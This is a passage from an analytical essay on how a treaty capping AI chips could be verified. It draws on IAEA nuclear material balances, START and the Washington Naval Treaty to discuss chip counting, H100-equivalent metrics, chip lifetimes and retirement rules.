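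Scher and colleagues' draft sets a tolerance for each site rather than for the total. Groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s can stay outside declared facilities without monitoring. A thousand offices with 16 each would hold 16,000 H100s. The draft forbids owners from linking these groups, combining them or moving them between sites to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would have to detect violations without a list of where the chips were.

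A tolerance also creates a political problem by making violations easier to dispute. An extra missile in a silo was hard to explain away, and inspectors could record it in a report that both sides kept. If a country is short 12,000 chips against a tolerance of 10,000, lawyers can argue about the shortfall and the country can blame a distributor's bookkeeping. The other side may also be unsure whether the country cheated. A government that wants to keep the agreement will be tempted to accept the excuse, while one that wants to leave can use the shortfall as a pretext.

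Governments have accepted looser figures than this, but only for things they had not limited. According to the National Research Council, official American estimates of Russia's total stock of nuclear weapons may have been uncertain by as much as 5,000 in either direction, when the whole world had about 30,000. The START treaties still worked because they limited missiles and the warheads on them, and set no limit on warheads in storage, which the negotiators could not count. A chip treaty could similarly limit only chips in large declared clusters, where a tolerance of a few hundred would be realistic. The uncounted chips outside those clusters could then exceed the violation size.

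## Balancing the books for interchangeable items

A kilogram of uranium can replace any other kilogram of the same type, just as one H100 can replace another. The IAEA has still kept track of uranium and plutonium for decades, although in Iraq its inspectors found the declared material in place and missed the secret programme. At many plants, they check whether the amount is right without trying to establish which uranium they are looking at. Chip inspectors could do the same instead of copying the item-by-item lists of the missile treaties.

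### Fuel assemblies and powders

The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes item facilities from bulk handling facilities. At an item facility, the nuclear material stays in separate, intact objects. Most reactors are item facilities because their fuel arrives in assemblies, bundles of sealed metal rods that stay whole until they leave. Inspectors count the assemblies, read their identification and check that nobody has opened them. At a bulk handling facility, such as an enrichment plant, workers process the material as a gas, powder or solution. Inspectors can't count separate objects there, so they compare the operator's weights, volumes and chemical analyses with their own measurements.

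The accounts work the same way in both. The IAEA divides a plant into one or more material balance areas, zones where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and can take stock of the contents when necessary. Most plants take a full inventory about once a year. The operator then calculates

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock found at the previous inventory, X is everything that has come in or been produced since, Y is everything that has left or been used up, and PE is the stock found now. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. MUF stands for material unaccounted for.

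At an item facility, the MUF should be zero. If a reactor's books show 60 assemblies and the inspectors find 59, there is either a clerical mistake or a missing assembly, and someone has to find out which. At a bulk facility, the MUF is rarely zero even when everyone is honest. Scales and laboratory analyses have errors, and some material stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators mostly have to estimate it. The MUF can also be negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained material.

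The glossary lists the standard deviation of the error expected when an operator closes the balance. It is 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 0.3% at uranium fuel factories, 1% at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel and 25% at waste stores.

### How much matters, and how soon

Inspectors judge a gap by comparing it with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture. The significant quantity corresponds to the violation size in a missile or chip treaty.

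At a large plant, measurement error can be many times the significant quantity. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the errors follow a bell curve and inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, a theft would have to exceed about 235 kg for them to have a 90% chance of noticing it. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, and at some plants the operator keeps detailed running accounts so that inspectors can close the balance more often.

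Inspectors also need to find a gap before the state can use the missing material. The glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts:

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material inside spent fuel | 1–3 months |
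| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months |

The IAEA calls this requirement timeliness. According to Baker, it typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive materials. He adds that critics consider these intervals outdated because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster.

Inspectors check for two patterns of diversion. A state can take a significant quantity all at once, which a quick check during the year should reveal, or take a little at a time and hope that measurement error hides it until the annual balance. With chips, a state could empty a server hall overnight or write off a few dozen working chips a day as broken.

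A chip treaty would need both a threshold quantity and a detection time, and the quantity would be harder to settle than it was for plutonium. Plutonium's eight-kilogram threshold is based on physics, which does not change. The number of chips needed for a dangerous training run falls as algorithms improve, so the parties would have to revise their figure every year or two. A diverted chip resembles plutonium metal because it needs no further processing, but Epoch AI notes that chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to a working data centre, and a large training run takes additional time. Quarterly balances might therefore reveal a diversion soon enough to interrupt a six-month run, but annual balances would often come too late.

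### Conditions that follow an amount

Some uranium suppliers add their own conditions to the IAEA's. Australia sells uranium only for peaceful purposes and only to countries that have signed a safeguards agreement with it, according to ASNO, its safeguards office. The uranium then passes through a few processing plants, where it mixes with uranium from elsewhere, and nobody can identify the Australian atoms afterwards.

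Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* explains the two principles that the nuclear industry uses to account for interchangeable material. Under equivalence, when Australian uranium loses its separate identity, Australia's conditions apply to an equal quantity of the same type of material. Under proportionality, when Australian uranium goes into a mixture, the conditions apply to the same share of whatever comes out. If 30% of the uranium in a reactor's fuel is Australian, so is 30% of the plutonium that forms in it. The government compares the system to a bank, whose customers expect to withdraw the right sum but not the same notes. Holders cannot move the conditions to an inferior material, for example by substituting natural uranium for enriched. *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), confirms that the conditions extend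 to plutonium produced from the uranium.

Holders can also exchange obligations, moving the Australian label from one quantity to an equal one. Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* records Friends of the Earth Sydney's objection that Australian atoms can end up in the French and British weapons programmes this way. The reply was that an equivalent volume stayed under Australian safeguards. Both can be true, but a rule that followed the atoms themselves would hardly help, because Australian uranium in a civilian reactor still frees other uranium for weapons.

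The same reasoning applies to chips. Suppose a cloud company owns 10,000 H100s and buys 10,000 more on condition that no military customer uses them. Under equivalence, it would have to keep any 10,000 of its 20,000 H100s out of military use. Technicians could then replace a failed chip with a spare without telling the supplier. Tying the condition to particular serial numbers would add little protection, because the new chips could take over the company's civilian work and free the old ones for the army. American export law, however, follows the individual chip, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that foreign resellers are liable under it too.

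Equivalence would stop working if the supplier had built features into the restricted chips that the other chips lacked, such as a location check, because the two sets would no longer be interchangeable. Proportionality has a more basic problem with chips, because an AI model can't be divided the way a batch of plutonium can. If 30% of the chips that trained a model carried a condition, the parties would have to apply the condition to the whole model or to none of it.

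### A stock balance for chips

The balance equation itself carries over to chips easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country holds 10 million AI chips at the start of a year. It receives 4 million, ships 500,000 abroad and destroys 200,000 under an agreed procedure that certifies each one. The book inventory is then

10,000,000 + 4,000,000 − 500,000 − 200,000 = 13,300,000

Inspectors find 13,260,000 chips, 40,000 (0.3%) fewer than the book inventory. At a uranium fuel factory, a 0.3% gap would be one standard deviation, which is too common to cause alarm. But if the treaty sets the size of a violation at 10,000 chips, this gap is four times that size.

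The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as timing. Four million chips a year is about 11,000 a day. If the books record a chip when the seller ships it, and inspectors count only chips that have arrived, each day's worth of chips in transit at the end of the year adds as much to the gap as a whole violation would. Just under four days' worth would account for all 40,000. Chips in transit at the start of the year would offset part of this, but a smaller part when sales are growing. Epoch AI notes that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker and not the company that will run the chip. A treaty would therefore need to define when a chip enters a country's account and set up a separate account for chips in transit.

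Breakage could also explain the gap. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 0.45% a year, a country whose stock grows from 10 million to 13.3 million chips would replace about 52,000. If technicians threw away most of the failed chips without certificates, the missing paperwork would account for the gap.

The gap could also come from smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 225,000 a year, more than five times the gap in the example, though the chips did not all come from one country.

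To find out which explanation is right, inspectors would need accounts for smaller areas than a whole country. Each large data centre could be its own balance area. The IAEA uses a catch-all account for small holdings at many minor sites in one state, and a chip treaty could do the same for university clusters and small server rooms. If 38,000 of the missing chips came from one company's three sites, inspectors would know where to look. If every site were short by 0.3%, bad records would be the more likely cause.

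The IAEA also matches shipments with receipts and sends states the results twice a year. If the sender of a drum of uranium reports 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference goes into the accounts and has to be explained. Similarly, a seller might report shipping 5,000 chips to a distributor that reports receiving 4,800. Chips diverted in transit would show up as a discrepancy like this as long as the receiving country belonged to the agreement and the distributor reported honestly. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that diversion in transit becomes easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, so the matching would matter more over time.

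A gap of zero proves less than it seems to. The glossary's list of ways to hide a diversion includes overstating what has left a plant and understating what has arrived. If the country in the example certified 240,000 chips as destroyed and kept 40,000 of them running in a secret hall, the book inventory would be 13,260,000 and the balance would close exactly. Inspectors therefore have to check each term in the equation separately:

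- The opening stock is the weakest term, because it depends on the first declaration.
- Receipts are the strongest, and Scher and Thiergart include inventory audits in their proposed inspections of chip factories.
- Exports should match what the buyer's government reports.
- Inspectors have to watch destruction or examine the remains.

Someone also has to decide what happens if a gap remains. According to Baker, the IAEA can in principle report a state to the United Nations because it cannot verify that the state is complying, even without proof that the state is making weapons. In practice, it mostly reports cases with clear evidence of a serious violation. A chip inspectorate would need the same power, because a company that had sold 40,000 chips abroad could otherwise blame the gap on warehouse errors for years.

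### What chips lack and plutonium has

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Plutonium can get stuck in pipes, while two careful people who count the same rack of chips will get the same number. A reactor also produces plutonium, in amounts the operator has to estimate from the reactor's power output, whereas a data centre produces no chips. Ansari compares a register that follows each chip from factory to destruction with nuclear material accounting. The comparison fits fuel assemblies much better than powders, so the gap between the register and a physical count should be zero.

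The remaining errors come from people and software, and they are harder to predict than a scale's errors. A nuclear operator can test its instruments and calculate in advance how large an innocent gap could be, but nobody knows yet how often data centre staff forget to record a chip's removal. If one record in a thousand is wrong in a stock of 13.3 million, 13,300 records are wrong, which is more than the violation size. If the errors were equally likely to add or drop a chip, they would nearly cancel, and the total would usually be off by only a hundred or two. But staff probably forget departures more often than they invent arrivals. If six errors in ten left a departed chip in the records and four dropped a chip that was still there, the gap would be about 2,700, and it could grow each year until someone corrected the records.

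Nuclear inspectors have physical evidence that chip inspectors would lack. Radiation detectors can distinguish a real fuel assembly from a dummy, and inspectors can wipe a surface and later find particles of uranium that the state never declared. A room that held 10,000 chips yesterday has no comparable trace of them today. Electricity bills and network logs might show that the chips were there, but the inspected company keeps those records.

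Chips have one advantage here, because a working chip can answer a signal. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a scheme in which chips report their own locations. If many of them suddenly went silent, that alone would alert the authorities. The paper also argues that a register is especially useful against developers who spread a training run over many small sites to avoid detection. Such a run is less efficient than one in a single data centre, so it needs more chips, and more chips are harder to keep off a register.

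The most serious difference is that a company can misuse chips without removing any. IAEA safeguards set no limit on how much uranium a country may own. They look for material that has left peaceful use, and a state that wants a bomb usually has to remove material from a declared plant or produce some in secret. A company can carry out a forbidden training run on declared chips in its declared data centre, and the stock balance would still be correct. (Reactors have a similar weakness, since an operator can slip undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium.) A balance can therefore verify a cap on the number of chips or a ban on moving them, but not a rule on how companies use them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues adds continuous on-site monitoring of what the chips are doing.

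### Identity or quantity

A treaty on AI chips can track either quantities or individual chips, whereas inspectors at an enrichment plant can only measure amounts of material. Under quantity accounting, each site reports how many chips of each model it received, sent away, destroyed and still has. Under identity accounting, a register lists every chip by its serial number or cryptographic key, as New START's database did for missiles.

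Quantity accounting needs far fewer records than a register of individual chips. In the example, 4.7 million chips arrived, left or were destroyed during the year. Recording them in lots of 1,000 would take 4,700 entries, while a register would need at least 4.7 million. The saving is mostly in staff, because they would investigate only the sites whose totals were off instead of every wrong record.

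Quantity accounting also ignores swaps, which is usually fine for interchangeable goods. If a company replaces a declared H100 with an undeclared one, the number of undeclared H100s stays the same. But a company could hide missing chips by borrowing replacements from another site during an inspection. The IAEA glossary lists borrowing material from another plant among the standard ways to hide a diversion, and racks of chips are easier to move than plutonium. To rule this out without serial numbers, inspectors would have to count every site at the same time or stop all movements until they finished. They would also have to count a whole hall to check its total, whereas with serial numbers a random sample is enough. And if customs officers seize a pallet of chips, they cannot use a total to determine who last had it.

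Identity accounting depends on identifiers that a government cannot forge. Checking them remotely need not be expensive. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay-based location checks would cost under $1 million for software development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. By comparison, Baker puts the IAEA's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million. The loss of secrecy is a bigger drawback, because a full register lets a rival government see when chips move and where they go, including to military sites. Site totals reveal the size of each site but less about what happens between inspections.

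A hybrid would keep most of the protection and reveal less. Factories would register every chip they make. Each data centre would keep its own list of serial numbers and send the inspectorate only its totals and a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry. Inspectors would pick a site at short notice, ask for its list, check it against the fingerprint and examine a random sample of the chips. Borrowed chips would not be on the list, and the company could not add them without changing the fingerprint.

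| | Quantity | Identity | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries a year in the example | About 4,700, in lots of 1,000 | At least 4.7 million | About 4,700, plus serial numbers from factories and lists held at each site |
| Chips borrowed for an inspection | Missed, unless inspectors count all sites at once | Caught | Caught, unless the owner put the same serial numbers on two lists beforehand |
| Origin of a seized chip | Unknown | Last declared holder | Factory, then the owners' lists |
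| What a rival government learns | Size of each site | Size of each site and every movement | Size of each site, plus the lists of inspected sites |
| Main cost | Full counts | Correcting records | Correcting records at inspected sites |

The IAEA already mixes methods in a similar way. When a reactor runs for more than a year between refuellings, inspectors rely on the seal they placed on the core at the previous inventory instead of making the operator shut the reactor down for the annual one. They check the fuel when the operator next opens the core. Chip inspectors could leave a busy cluster running behind sealed rack doors for a few weeks, though frequent repairs would make longer periods difficult.

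The United States has not settled on one method either. According to Avellar and Grunewald, companies with a special US authorisation for foreign data centres must already keep inventory logs and report every six months. That would be enough for a half-yearly balance. The Chip Security Act also leaves the choice of method open, and Newsroom America lists a company's own statements among the methods the bill would accept.

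The hybrid's weak point is that a chip can appear on two lists. A company could list the same chips at two sites in advance, then truck them to whichever site the inspectors chose. The fingerprints would match at either site, so the inspectors would notice the duplication only if they opened both lists. If they open one list in ten at random, they will open both lists of a given pair about once in a hundred rounds. Closing this gap would require a computer that both governments trust to compare all the lists without showing them to anyone.

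## Chips of unequal power and short service life

Registers and stock balances count whole chips, which works as long as the chips are the same. Newer models can replace H100s, but the number each chip replaces changes with every generation.

If a treaty let each country own a million AI chips, a country could multiply its computing power without exceeding the limit. Replacing a million A100s with a million TPUv7s, which are equivalent to 2.3 million H100s, would give it about seven times as much computing power.

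Chip sales are already shifting towards more powerful models without a treaty limit. In one quarter, TPU shipments grew by 65% while the computing power shipped grew by 100%, a gap that Josh You attributes to such a shift in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful than three months earlier. A limit on the number of chips would speed up this shift, because owners would fill their quotas with the most powerful chips they could buy.

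What counts as one chip is open to argument. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips is a package containing two pieces of silicon, called dies. In late 2025 Jensen Huang put the company's Blackwell shipments at six million, but he was counting dies, so Epoch AI halved the number. A cap on packages would give designers a strong reason to put four dies in their next package.

### Tonnage and throw-weight

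Battleships presented the same difficulty, because a limit on their number would have encouraged each country to build bigger ones. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the combined tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The long-run limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

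Scher and colleagues cite this treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already own. The United States and other powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships, which the treaty listed by name. The parties also gave each other inventories of their ships and tonnage and promised to report replacements.

The negotiators first had to agree on how to weigh a ship. They chose "standard displacement", which included the crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. This suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to carry enough fuel to cross oceans. Tonnage did not measure a ship's firepower, so the treaty limited gun size separately. It provided for no inspectors, and Italy and Japan later built cruisers well above the 10,000 tons it allowed.

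START I limited the total capacity of each side's ballistic missiles as well as the numbers of launchers and warheads. Under the text published by the U.S. Department of State, each side had seven years to reduce the total throw-weight of its deployed ballistic missiles to 3,600 tonnes. Throw-weight is the load a missile can deliver, including its re-entry vehicles and the parts that aim and release them. The limit mattered because a large missile with few warheads has room for more, which its owner could add quickly if the treaty collapsed.

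START I also used throw-weight to keep a new type of missile from counting for too few warheads. Most new types counted for at least as many re-entry vehicles as would fit into 40% of the missile's throw-weight, using the lightest vehicle tested on that type. For example, if a missile had a throw-weight of 2,500 kg and its lightest vehicle weighed 300 kg, three vehicles would fit into the 1,000 kg allowance. The missile would count as at least three warheads even if it had only ever flown with two.

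Neither government had to trust the other's figures for throw-weight, because each side broadcast measurements from its missiles during flight tests and handed over the recordings afterwards. Each could encrypt the data from at most eleven flights a year. Analysts could estimate the load from the missile's acceleration. Chip inspectors could do something similar at much lower cost by running a standard test program on a few chips of each model. They would then count the chips of each model at a site and multiply by the agreed weight for that model, much as analysts under START I multiplied the number of missiles by the warheads attributed to each.

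A capacity limit also avoids having to define which chips are AI chips. Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates them from other advanced chips, so their draft adds up computing power regardless of how a chip is labeled. One gaming card would add little to the total, but a warehouse full of them could cross the threshold.

### How to score a chip

Epoch AI's H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues use a related measure called total processing performance (TPP), which American export controls also use:

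TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its H100-equivalents.

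The draft sets its cluster threshold at 16 H100s, or 16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion operations a second. It also gives 15,824 as the TPP of a single H100, so a negotiator who left out the unit could confuse the two and be off by a factor of 16.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by bit length so that the chip scores about the same whichever number format its owner uses. Most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the two changes cancel out. Epoch AI says that for this reason the choice between 8-bit speed and TPP usually makes little difference. Both measures can still mislead in several ways.

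The first problem is chips whose speed does not rise in proportion as the number format shrinks. Suppose a chip matches the H100 on 8-bit numbers but runs three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. It would count as one H100 by its 8-bit TPP and as 1.5 by its 4-bit TPP. The draft does not specify which format to use. START I counted a new missile by the most re-entry vehicles it had carried in a test, and a chip treaty could likewise use a chip's highest score in any format.

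Old chips, by contrast, can be overcounted. The A100 counts as almost a third of an H100, but its fast 8-bit arithmetic works only on whole numbers, and training normally needs numbers with a fractional part. Epoch AI says major laboratories now train in 8-bit formats. For that work the A100 must use 16-bit numbers instead, which gives it about a sixth of the H100's speed on paper.

Ignoring memory causes larger errors. The H200 and H100 have the same rated speed, so each counts as one H100-equivalent, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and can hold a much larger part of a model. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, has 0.15 of the H100's speed but more memory, at 96 gigabytes. Epoch AI cites an analysts' estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Those chips equal 150,000 H100s by speed but 1.2 million by memory. A Chinese negotiator would therefore argue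 for counting by speed, and an American one for counting by memory.

Scher and colleagues partly address this by counting memory as well as speed in their definition of a cluster. A group of chips qualifies if it has more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes. Ten H200s or 14 H20s would cross the memory threshold, but it would take 107 H20s to cross the speed threshold. Their unit of account is still based on speed, because they consider operations per second more important than memory.

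That is a reasonable choice for an agreement about training but a weaker one for an agreement about running finished models (inference). Fast links between chips also matter a great deal for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Under a treaty, a country could replace old chips with new ones, hold its H100-equivalents constant and still run far more agents.

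Software also changes what a chip can do after it leaves the factory. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses half of a chip's rated speed. Raising this to three-quarters would add as much usable computing power as buying 50% more chips, without changing the chip count. Inspectors could try to measure actual performance, but they would then have to assess every laboratory's software as well as its hardware.

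Rated speed is a workable unit for a treaty because inspectors can check it and owners can't easily change it, but it is a poor measure of what the parties care about. The parties would need a table giving each chip model a weight, as START I had for each type of missile, and someone would have to add to it constantly. Epoch AI's estimates since 2022 cover nine models from Nvidia alone, while the two sides in START I had 18 existing types of ballistic missile between them in 1991. If a chip is slow only because of its software settings, it should count at full speed, just as a Minuteman III kept its full warhead number under START I until its owner physically altered it.

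### When a missile or a chip stops counting

Under START I, most items counted until their owner eliminated them by an agreed procedure. The owner destroyed silos where they stood, and generally took bombers, submarine launchers and mobile missiles to declared conversion or elimination sites. The other side checked by satellite and inspection.

Owners could eliminate missiles kept in silos and submarines by any method that left them unusable for their original purpose. The negotiators could probably be lenient because these missiles were useless without a silo or a launch tube, and the treaty counted both. The rules were stricter for mobile missiles because they could be hidden and launched from a vehicle. Chips are more like mobile missiles because they fit into any suitable server.

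Elimination worked because it was rare and planned. Each side had three years to cut its deployed missiles and bombers to 2,100, two more to reach 1,900 and another two to reach 1,600. The treaty also allowed modernisation and replacement, but each new type took years to develop.

A stock of chips turns over much faster. Suppose the computing power added each year grows by a factor g. The share of all the computing power ever sold that is less than n years old is then

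1 − 1/gⁿ

Epoch AI estimates 2.5-fold annual growth, which makes the share for two years 1 − 1/2.5² = 84%. The table shows the breakdown by age.

| Age of chips | Share of all computing power ever sold |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 60% |
| 1 to 2 years | 24% |
| 2 to 3 years | 9.6% |
| 3 to 4 years | 3.8% |
| Over 4 years | 2.6% |

The calculation assumes steady growth. The faster growth of 2023 makes the oldest groups even smaller. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there, the last two years would eventually account for 56% of the total.

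Even a perfect first declaration would therefore cover only 16% of the computing power two years later. The declared chips would take up a larger share of the counting work, because older chips are weaker and more of them are needed to supply the same power. If the average chip becomes 1.5 times as powerful each year, the number of chips sold grows about 1.7-fold a year, and chips more than two years old would make up 36% of all chips. Inspectors who gave every serial number equal attention would then spend more than a third of their time on 16% of the computing power. They could instead begin with the newest models and accept rougher totals for the old ones. This would not suit a treaty that capped production, because the old chips would then keep their share of the computing power.

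Eliminating chips would be a much bigger job than eliminating missiles was. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips last three to six years, so nearly all of the 20 million shipped by the end of 2025 would reach the end of their lives by the end of 2031. That is an average of about 3.3 million a year, ten times the rate at which states destroyed their 8.67 million declared chemical munitions. Chips sold from 2026 onward would add to that total. Shredders could handle this many chips fairly easily because chips, unlike chemical munitions, contain no nerve agent, but someone would have to check that the chips being shredded are the ones listed in the register.

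### Do old chips lose their value?

These estimates assume that owners retire chips after a few years, but few chips seem to fail that early. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 98% of a batch would still be working after five years, though the sample was small and failures might rise with age. Owners mostly seem to retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and floor space, a decision that depends on prices.

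Company accounts also point to a life of five or six years, because companies spread a server's cost over the years they expect to use it. In 2025 Alphabet was using six years, Meta had just moved to five and a half, and Amazon had cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware was changing so quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued that year that the big technology companies were overstating their profits by using periods that were too long. Neither position settles the question, since the companies benefit from long periods and Burry was betting on falling share prices.

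Rental prices are better evidence, and in 2026 they went against Burry. On 7 September, the trading platform Ornn put the price of an H100 at $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The H100 was then four years old, and by January it had already fallen to less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Customers who could not get enough of the newer chips were renting the old ones.

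The level of these prices is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual deals in mid-October with the median advertised rate of $3.53, which came from only 36 listings. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 and H200 prices were still rising from week to week in late November.

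Even the lower October figure is high for an old chip. An owner who rented out an H100 at $2.74 an hour, around the clock for a year, would take in about $24,000 before paying for electricity and the rest of the server. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia charged between $27,000 and $35,000 for the chip in 2023. An owner who could rent out a working H100 at that rate would not sell it for scrap, so its resale value must have been substantial too. H100 prices are weaker evidence about the A100, which dates from 2020.

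The September prices also allow a rough test of H100-equivalents. A B200 cost $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100, and its rated speed is a little more than twice as high, so price was roughly proportional to speed. But an H200 cost $4.56 an hour, 39% more than an H100, although the two chips have the same rated speed and differ mainly in memory.

A chip's share of the world's computing power falls faster than its usefulness. An H100 sold in 2023 is a tiny part of today's total, but it still does as many operations a second as when it was new. Much of its price in 2026 reflected a shortage, which could end. But a treaty that capped production would create another shortage, giving owners more reason to keep old chips running.

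### Three rules for retiring a chip

A treaty has to specify when a chip no longer counts. The table compares three possible rules, none of which is in force. Scher and colleagues' draft contains the destruction rule. Baker suggests a period in storage as an alternative to inspecting the sites where chips are destroyed. Expiry by age is the simplest rule to run.

| Rule | A chip stops counting when | What inspectors must be able to trust |
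|---|---|---|
| Certified destruction | Inspectors certify that it has been destroyed | The identity of every chip they see destroyed |
| Storage until obsolete | It has spent an agreed period in storage and then goes for destruction | The seals and cameras at the warehouse |
| Expiry by age | It reaches a set age | The date of manufacture |

Scher and colleagues would count broken, defective and surplus chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners would need oversight to destroy chips and permission to salvage or sell their parts. A government therefore could not lower its count by declaring a working chip broken.

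Certificates of destruction are open to abuse because, under a cap, destroying an H100 makes room for one H100-equivalent of new chips. A cheat could put H100 labels on 10,000 H20s, have them destroyed, and keep the real H100s in a secret data hall. The H20s are equal to only 1,500 H100-equivalents, so the cheat would gain 8,500. Inspectors could catch this by testing each chip's speed before shredding it. If the chips no longer work, inspectors would have to open the packages and examine the silicon, at least for a sample.

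The rule also burdens honest owners. At the same replacement rate, the owners of 20 million chips would need about 90,000 certificates a year. If each dead chip stays on the books for three months, about 22,500 of them would take up room under the cap at any time. Technicians and repair companies would also lose a source of spare parts. The memory in an H200 costs $1,400 to $2,800, based on Epoch AI's figure of $10 to $20 a gigabyte, so there would be some temptation to remove it first.

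Baker suggests keeping retired chips in a monitored warehouse until they are obsolete, when it no longer matters much whether every one is shredded. Inspectors could seal a single building and check the seals, which is much less work than testing millions of chips.

Chips could take more than four years to become obsolete. Judging by the 2026 rental market, the H100 would not have been obsolete after that time. If the treaty bans training runs above a fixed number of operations, as Scher and colleagues propose, old chips may never become obsolete, because they can still perform that many operations, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same number.

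Stored chips that still work are a reserve. If a country runs 10 million H100-equivalents, replaces a fifth of them each year and must store the old ones for three years, it will have 6 million in storage. If these count towards the cap, owners will put off retiring chips. If they do not count, the government can break the seals, install the chips and increase its computing power by 60%, provided it has the buildings and electricity.

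START I's negotiators had the same worry about spare mobile missiles. They limited each side to 250 non-deployed mobile missiles and required them to be stored at least 100 kilometres from areas where missiles of that type were deployed. A chip treaty could also cap the number in storage and keep warehouses away from data centres with spare power. Chips are easier to move than missiles, so the distance would cause a shorter delay, perhaps a day.

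Under an age-based expiry rule, a chip would drop out of the count after, say, four years, wherever it was and whether or not it still worked, so nobody would have to certify anything. While sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the rule would do little harm, since it would exclude only 2.6% of all the computing power ever sold.

A rule that stops counting chips after four years would fail badly under a cap. Suppose the limit is 10 million H100-equivalents and chips last six years. A country could fill the limit with chips under four years old and keep running the older ones. If it replaced chips at a steady rate, it would eventually have 15 million H100-equivalents. It could also legally collect expired chips from other countries and put them in a cluster that inspectors had no right to visit. The parties could limit the damage by exempting old chips from the cap but keeping them on the register,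 so that owners still had to report their location.

The choice of starting date also matters. A model's release date is the simplest to check because it is public, whereas the date a particular chip left the factory depends on the manufacturer's records. But Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips in late 2025, three years after the first H100s shipped. Under a four-year limit running from the model's release, some of those chips would have dropped out of the count before they were a year old.

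## Items that are sold, rented and smuggled

A missile or bomber under the START treaties normally belonged to one government for its whole life. It left that government's count when the government destroyed, converted or launched it, and it almost never entered another country's count. Companies sell and rent AI chips across borders, so a treaty would first have to settle which country each chip counts toward.

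### How the treaties kept missiles in one account

Article XIII of New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, barred each side from transferring its strategic arms to third parties, and Article IV barred basing them outside the owner's territory. Submarines could still patrol and visit foreign ports, and bombers could go abroad temporarily if the owner reported it. Article XVI of START I, in the U.S. Department of State text, barred only international obligations that conflicted with the treaty, but a separate agreed statement ruled out transfers.

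Both treaties made an exception for existing "patterns of cooperation", mainly with Britain. The British navy draws its Trident II missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy at a base in Georgia. Once a missile went aboard a British submarine, it counted towards nobody's limit, because Britain was not a party. Britain has rights to only a few dozen missiles, so the gap was small. A chip treaty that left out a country with large data centres would have a much bigger gap of the same kind.

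START I's national accounts also broke down once when no missile had moved, because the Soviet Union dissolved five months after the treaty was signed. Soviet strategic arms were now in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Those four countries and the United States signed a protocol in Lisbon in May 1992 that made all of them parties, but the treaty did not take effect until December 1994. If a chip treaty counted by owner, a company takeover could move a whole data centre from one country's account to another's overnight.

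### From the factory to the second-hand market

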